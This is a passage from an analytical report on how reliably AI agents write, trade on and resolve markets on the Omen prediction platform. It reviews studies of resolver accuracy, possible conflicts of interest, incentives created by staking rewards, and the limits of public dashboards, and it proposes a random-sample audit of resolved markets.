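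The models' level of agreement was more useful for flagging unreliable answers. All three models agreed with high average confidence on 47% of the questions, and they were right on 97.9% of those. When one model disagreed, the majority was right only 58% of the time.

A resolver could use this by asking several Mechs that run different models and posting a large bond only when they confidently agree. Valory's documentation does not describe this approach. Kota would send the remaining questions to people, but on Omen somebody would have to pay them, and a $10 market leaves little money for that.

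### Disputed markets

Disputed questions are a harder test, and the closest to what the resolver faces when someone challenges its answer. On Polymarket, disputes can go to a vote among holders of the UMA token. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) tested five models with web access on 259 disputed markets that had since reached a final outcome. Each model decided each market three times, using only information from before the ruling.

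DeepSeek V3.1 matched the final ruling in 89.6% of markets, Qwen Max in 89.2% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 88.0%. These three scores are too close to rank the models. GPT-4o matched it in 78.4%, and a version of GPT-4o built for web search in 71.4%. The scores may be somewhat too high, because only an instruction in the prompt restricted the use of later information, and a model could still have come across news of the ruling.

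The repeated runs help in judging whether the resolver should reuse an evaluation. Qwen Max gave the same answer all three times in 96% of markets, so paying for another evaluation from the same model would seldom change the answer. GPT-4o was that consistent in only 64% of markets. If a Mech uses a consistent model, it is better to respond to a challenge by asking a different model or searching for new evidence.

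Wen and colleagues also tested whether models could predict disputes from a market's rules. They mixed 549 disputed markets with 549 undisputed ones, so guessing would score 50%. The best model scored 57% and GPT-4o only 40%. They conclude that disputes arise mainly from events and conflicting reports, and that the clarity of the wording doesn't seem decisive. That conclusion goes too far, because the test shows only that these models, given twelve examples, couldn't spot the troublesome wording. Still, an operator couldn't rely on such a model to pick out the markets that need larger bonds.

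### Rulings and facts

These studies count a model as correct when it matches the platform's ruling, but a ruling can be wrong or arguable. Wen and colleagues describe a Polymarket question, on which people traded more than $200 million, about whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would wear a suit before July 2025. Zelenskyy went to a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers, which the BBC and other outlets called a suit, but the final ruling was No. This kind of test would mark a model wrong for agreeing with the BBC and would favor a model that had learned how the voters tend to rule.

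A market's rules can require an answer that differs from what happened. In a16z crypto's *When prediction markets fail*, Stanford political economist Andrew Hall describes a market on when a US government shutdown would end. Its contract relied on the Office of Personnel Management's website. President Trump signed the funding bill on 12 November, but the office didn't update its site until the 13th, so traders who had picked the 12th lost. A resolver that relied on the news would have given the actual date but broken the contract's rules.

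Hall suggests fixing the exact model and prompt before trading starts, so that traders can study how the model is likely to rule. The model would still make mistakes, but traders could allow for them in their prices. Valory's instructions don't commit the resolver to a model or prompt in advance, so Omen traders have less information for predicting its answer.

Neither Valory nor Gnosis appears to have published an error rate for resolutions on Omen. In July 2024 Gnosis put the accuracy of its best trading agents at around 65%, but that figure and Olas's accuracy figures are for forecasts made before the event. The tests on other platforms suggest a single Mech's answers could be wrong in 5% to almost 20% of markets, depending on the questions. Most of those tests used models that are now at least a year old, so a Mech with a current model may do better. It would still need to find the right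 source, which could remain the harder part on obscure topics.

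## Checking whether a machine-run market can be trusted

Omen's agents can catch one another's mistakes only if they reach their conclusions independently. That is harder when one developer, Valory, supplies much of the software they use to write questions, trade and resolve markets.

### Who controls each step

| Step | What Valory and Olas document | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Writing and funding | Valory publishes the market creator | Who runs the live copies |
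| Forecasting | Anyone can sell forecasts on the Mech Marketplace | How many sellers most traders use |
| Trading | Valory's trader follows one market-creator address by default | Who owns that address |
| Resolving | Valory publishes the resolver, and its operator chooses which creators to cover | Whether that operator also runs a market creator |

The default in Valory's *omenstrat-quickstart*, the instructions for running the agent, is to trade only in markets opened by certain addresses. Owners can add other addresses, but until they do, an outsider won't attract these traders by writing better questions.

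Olas' *Data verification*, a page on how Olas calculates its statistics, puts market creators and closers in one category with a single agent ID. An ID stands for a type of agent, so the same software has probably done both jobs, though different people may have run it. Valory has since given the resolver its own code repository. One person can run agents in more than one role, however. Valory published a demo, archived in May 2025, that let one user run both a market creator and a trader from a script.

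One operator could therefore write a question, bet on it and report the answer. Nothing Valory or Olas has published suggests that anyone has cheated this way, and a company trying to start a new kind of market has an innocent reason to build every part itself. Cheating would leave traces, because the blockchain records which addresses opened each market, held its tokens and posted the answer. But it doesn't record who owns an address, so an operator could hide its involvement by using a different address for each step.

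A milder conflict of interest remains even if everyone is honest, because Olas publishes its traders' accuracy and measures it against answers that Valory's resolver may have given.

### When traders and the resolver make the same mistake

Traders and resolvers both buy answers from Mechs. If they use similar Mechs, the same wrong answer can move the price and then become the official outcome, and the traders who relied on it will count as correct.

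Suppose a Mech misleads traders in 10 of 100 yes-or-no markets, so their true accuracy is 90%, and the resolver also gets 10 wrong. If the mistakes are unrelated, the traders and the resolver agree in about 82 markets (81 where both are right and one where both are wrong), so the traders' measured accuracy is about 82%. If they make the same ten mistakes, they agree every time and the measured accuracy is 100%.

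The way traders choose Mechs could make this worse. By default, Valory's trader mostly picks the tool with the best record and tries one at random about 10% of the time. This is sensible for each owner but could lead hundreds of agents to the same few tools. If the records are based on declared outcomes, a tool that shares the resolver's mistakes will also look better than one that gets those questions right.

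Early traders had little variety to choose from. *Olas Staking & Proof of Active Agent* describes a Mech that found news through Google and calculated probabilities with OpenAI's models. Agents that relied on it shared a search engine and a model supplier.

The traders' and the resolver's mistakes probably overlap only in part. Traders get their forecasts before the event, and the resolver gets its answer afterwards, when there should be better evidence. If all the traders had bought the same forecasts and the resolver had repeated them, accuracy would be close to 100%, well above the 68% that Olas reported in June 2026. Misread questions are more likely to affect both sides, because new evidence doesn't correct a misreading. A Mech that interprets the hurricane question as covering the Pacific will probably interpret it the same way after the storm.

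### How an agent can profit from losing bets

To earn staking rewards, an owner locks up OLAS, the network's token, and runs an agent that passes an activity check. Moscatiello and colleagues describe a check for traders that requires enough new requests to Mechs within a set period. It doesn't measure whether the agent's bets made money. An agent could even pass the check, as described, by buying forecasts without betting on them.

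Olas defines two measures of return on investment (ROI). Partial ROI counts profit from the markets alone, while Final ROI adds staking rewards, converted to dollars. These rewards can give an owner good reason to keep running an agent that loses money on its bets. Suppose an agent bets 20 xDAI in a month, spends another 1 xDAI on Mechs and fees, and collects 17 xDAI. It has lost 4 xDAI, a Partial ROI of −19%. Staking rewards worth 6 xDAI would turn that into a gain of 2 xDAI, a Final ROI of about 10%.

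Valory's default settings suggest that rewards influence how much agents trade. The trader stops once it has met its staking target, whereas an owner who expected further bets to be profitable would probably let it continue. It is still selective, skipping bets with a potential net profit below 0.1 xDAI.

Subsidies can help a market by giving new traders a reason to turn up before there is much to win, and those traders' losses can attract others with better information. Moscatiello and colleagues expect revenue from successful agents to replace newly issued tokens over time. But rewards for activity also keep in poor forecasters whom losses would normally drive out. The same white paper suggests rewarding market creators for the number of markets they open, perhaps with a check on how much money is in them. Without a test of quality, that would reward duplicate markets too.

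Olas's website has a live display for average ROI, but neither Olas nor Valory seems to have published a lasting record of average returns with and without rewards. In its fourth-quarter 2025 report, Olas highlighted one agent with a month-to-date return of 85%, a figure that doesn't separate betting from staking. With more than 300 agents running, one could also do very well by luck, so the result is little help in judging a typical agent.

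### Whether AI traders pool what they know

A market price is most useful when it combines information that no single trader has. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026) tested whether AI traders can produce such prices in 4,076 artificial markets. In each market, three agents with £1,000 each took turns trading on whether a company's profits would exceed a target. The answer depended on whether sales were high in each of three countries. No agent knew this for all three countries, but together the agents always had enough information to work out the answer.

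In the markets that Galanis calls Hard, the answer is Yes only if sales are high in all three countries, and each agent knows about one country. Sales are high in all three. The first agent knows this about its own country and gives each of the other two a 50% chance, so it should set the price of Yes at 0.25. The second agent can infer that the first country's sales are high, because otherwise the first agent would have set the price at zero, and should raise it to 0.50. The third can then infer that sales are high in both other countries, and should raise the price to 1.

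In the Very Hard markets, the answer is Yes only if exactly two of three countries have high sales, and each agent knows about two of the countries. The second agent should leave the price at 0.50, and the third has to work out what the unchanged price implies about the country it can't see.

Galanis began with eight mostly small or older models, then repeated the experiment in April 2026 with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The table gives the share of markets where the final price was within 0.10 of the correct value. From the first experiment, it includes only the four teams that scored highest on a general index of AI ability.

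| Difficulty | Four strongest earlier teams | April 2026 teams |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 66.0% | 80.6% |
| Medium | 86.8% | 100% |
| Hard | 43.8% | 51.4% |
| Very Hard | 22.2% | 16.7% |

The April models were more cautious when they failed. Only 10% of their Very Hard markets ended confidently wrong, compared with 30% across all the earlier teams, while 66% ended near 0.50. A price near 0.50 does less damage than a confident mistake, but it doesn't help anyone who wants a forecast.

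Galanis found no measurable improvement from letting agents trade for more rounds, post public comments or read lessons from earlier markets. In the first set of markets, the average trader lost £46 but would have earned £25 with perfect reasoning.

The experiment is only a rough guide to Omen, and newer models may do better. Galanis also knew every correct answer in advance and gave the agents different private information. Omen's traders mostly use public news, often through the same Mechs, so they may have much less to learn from one another's trades.

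### The case for using agents anyway

Olas and Gnosis argue that agents cost less than people. Their argument is strongest for obscure markets, which an agent can follow day and night. *The Prediction Agent Economy* describes hypothetical cheap forecasts of whether a proposal would raise an organisation's revenue, or whether someone would hack a particular smart contract. If nobody would otherwise have forecast these things, even a price that isn't very accurate could be useful.

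However, the agents' constant participation depends partly on staking rewards and could fall if the rewards fell. Cheap markets also tend to have small pools and bonds, so getting a false answer accepted costs little. Some of the essay's other examples, such as whether a date will be successful, have no public source for a resolver to check.

Olas also emphasises that the agents' activity is public, and that anyone can trace its daily figures back to transactions on Gnosis Chain. This is an advantage over a company's private database, but the blockchain can prove only that an agent answered Yes, so somebody still has to check whether that answer was correct.

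### What the public dashboards measure

Valory's dashboards and data files cover trades, profits, errors by Mech tools and the share of requests each tool answered correctly over the previous two months. They also count the markets that ended as Invalid each day. A rise in that count would be a useful warning of bad questions, but the count leaves out markets that should have ended as Invalid and got a Yes or No instead.

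Valory also tests Mech tools on old questions, the latest from 2022, in its *Olas Predict Benchmark*. Valory warns that the models may have learned some of the answers in training. The results may help developers compare tools, but they are weak evidence of how well a tool forecasts new events.

For closed markets, Valory measures the distance between the final price and the declared outcome:

score = −ln(probability the market gave to the declared outcome)

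| Probability given to the declared outcome | Score |
|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.051 |
| 0.75 | 0.288 |
| 0.50 | 0.693 |
| 0.10 | 2.303 |
| Almost 0 | Capped at 20 |

Lower scores are better, and the measure penalizes confident mistakes far more than mild ones, so a few very bad scores can dominate an average. Galanis used the same measure, and the median in the first 1,772 markets was 0.089 while the average was 5.18. Valory's charts show both, and the median is the better guide to a typical market.

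The score is misleading if the declared outcome is wrong. Suppose Yes costs 0.95 and the true answer is No. If the resolver declares Yes, the market gets an excellent score of 0.051, but its score under the correct outcome would be about 3.0. A market can also score well because it stayed open after the news came out. The price from a fixed time before the outcome was known would be a better test of forecasting.

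Olas's success rate has similar problems. It compares the latest 10,000 bets in answered markets with the recorded answers, but leaves out Invalid markets even though traders can lose money on them. The published query also doesn't check that an answer is final, so it could count one that someone later overturns. Because many agents bet on the same markets, the 10,000 bets may cover far fewer separate questions.

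Valory doesn't seem to have published recent values for invalid markets, tool accuracy or price distance outside its live charts, which haven't always worked. Hugging Face, which hosts them, has shown a runtime error for the main trader dashboard. It has also listed Valory's *olas_predict_live_markets*, which covers open markets, as "sleeping", meaning the app had shut down after a period without visitors. Gnosis's *prediction-market-agent* links to a separate dashboard of its own agents' blockchain activity.

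### How to audit the answers

An audit would need people to work out the answers for themselves:

1. List every Omen market that closed in a chosen period and draw 200 at random.
2. Give two reviewers the full question and its closing time, but not the recorded answer, the price or any Mech's reasoning.
3. Have each reviewer research the answer separately and save the evidence. A third person settles disagreements.
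4. Compare their answers with the final ones on Reality.eth. Count wrong answers, and separately count questions that were invalid, whether or not the market ended that way.
5. Search the full list of markets for duplicates of each question in the sample, and check whether they resolved the same way.

If the reviewers found 10 wrong answers among the 200, the estimated error rate would be 5%, with a 95% interval of about 2.7% to 9.0%. Finding 40 in 800 would narrow the interval to about 3.7% to 6.7%. If two reviewers each spent 20 minutes on every question, the smaller sample would take them about 130 hours in total. That is small compared with the $400,000 that Presagio's team requested for the new interface.

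The result would help readers interpret the agents' published accuracy of 68%. If wrong answers affected 5% of bets, the true accuracy could be anywhere from 63% to 73%, depending on whether the errors mostly helped or hurt the agents' scores.

The final prices in the ten wrong markets would help show which was happening. If traders strongly favoured the wrong answer, they and the resolver probably made the same mistake. If they favoured the right one, the problem was more likely in the resolution. The auditor could also check whether the addresses that posted wrong answers held the tokens that paid out. A match would justify a closer look but wouldn't prove fraud, since honest traders also have good reason to report outcomes.

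A random sample would probably contain few disputed markets, so the auditor should draw a second sample from those and report it separately. The auditor should also break down the results by market creator, because careful questions from one creator could hide a high error rate in another's.
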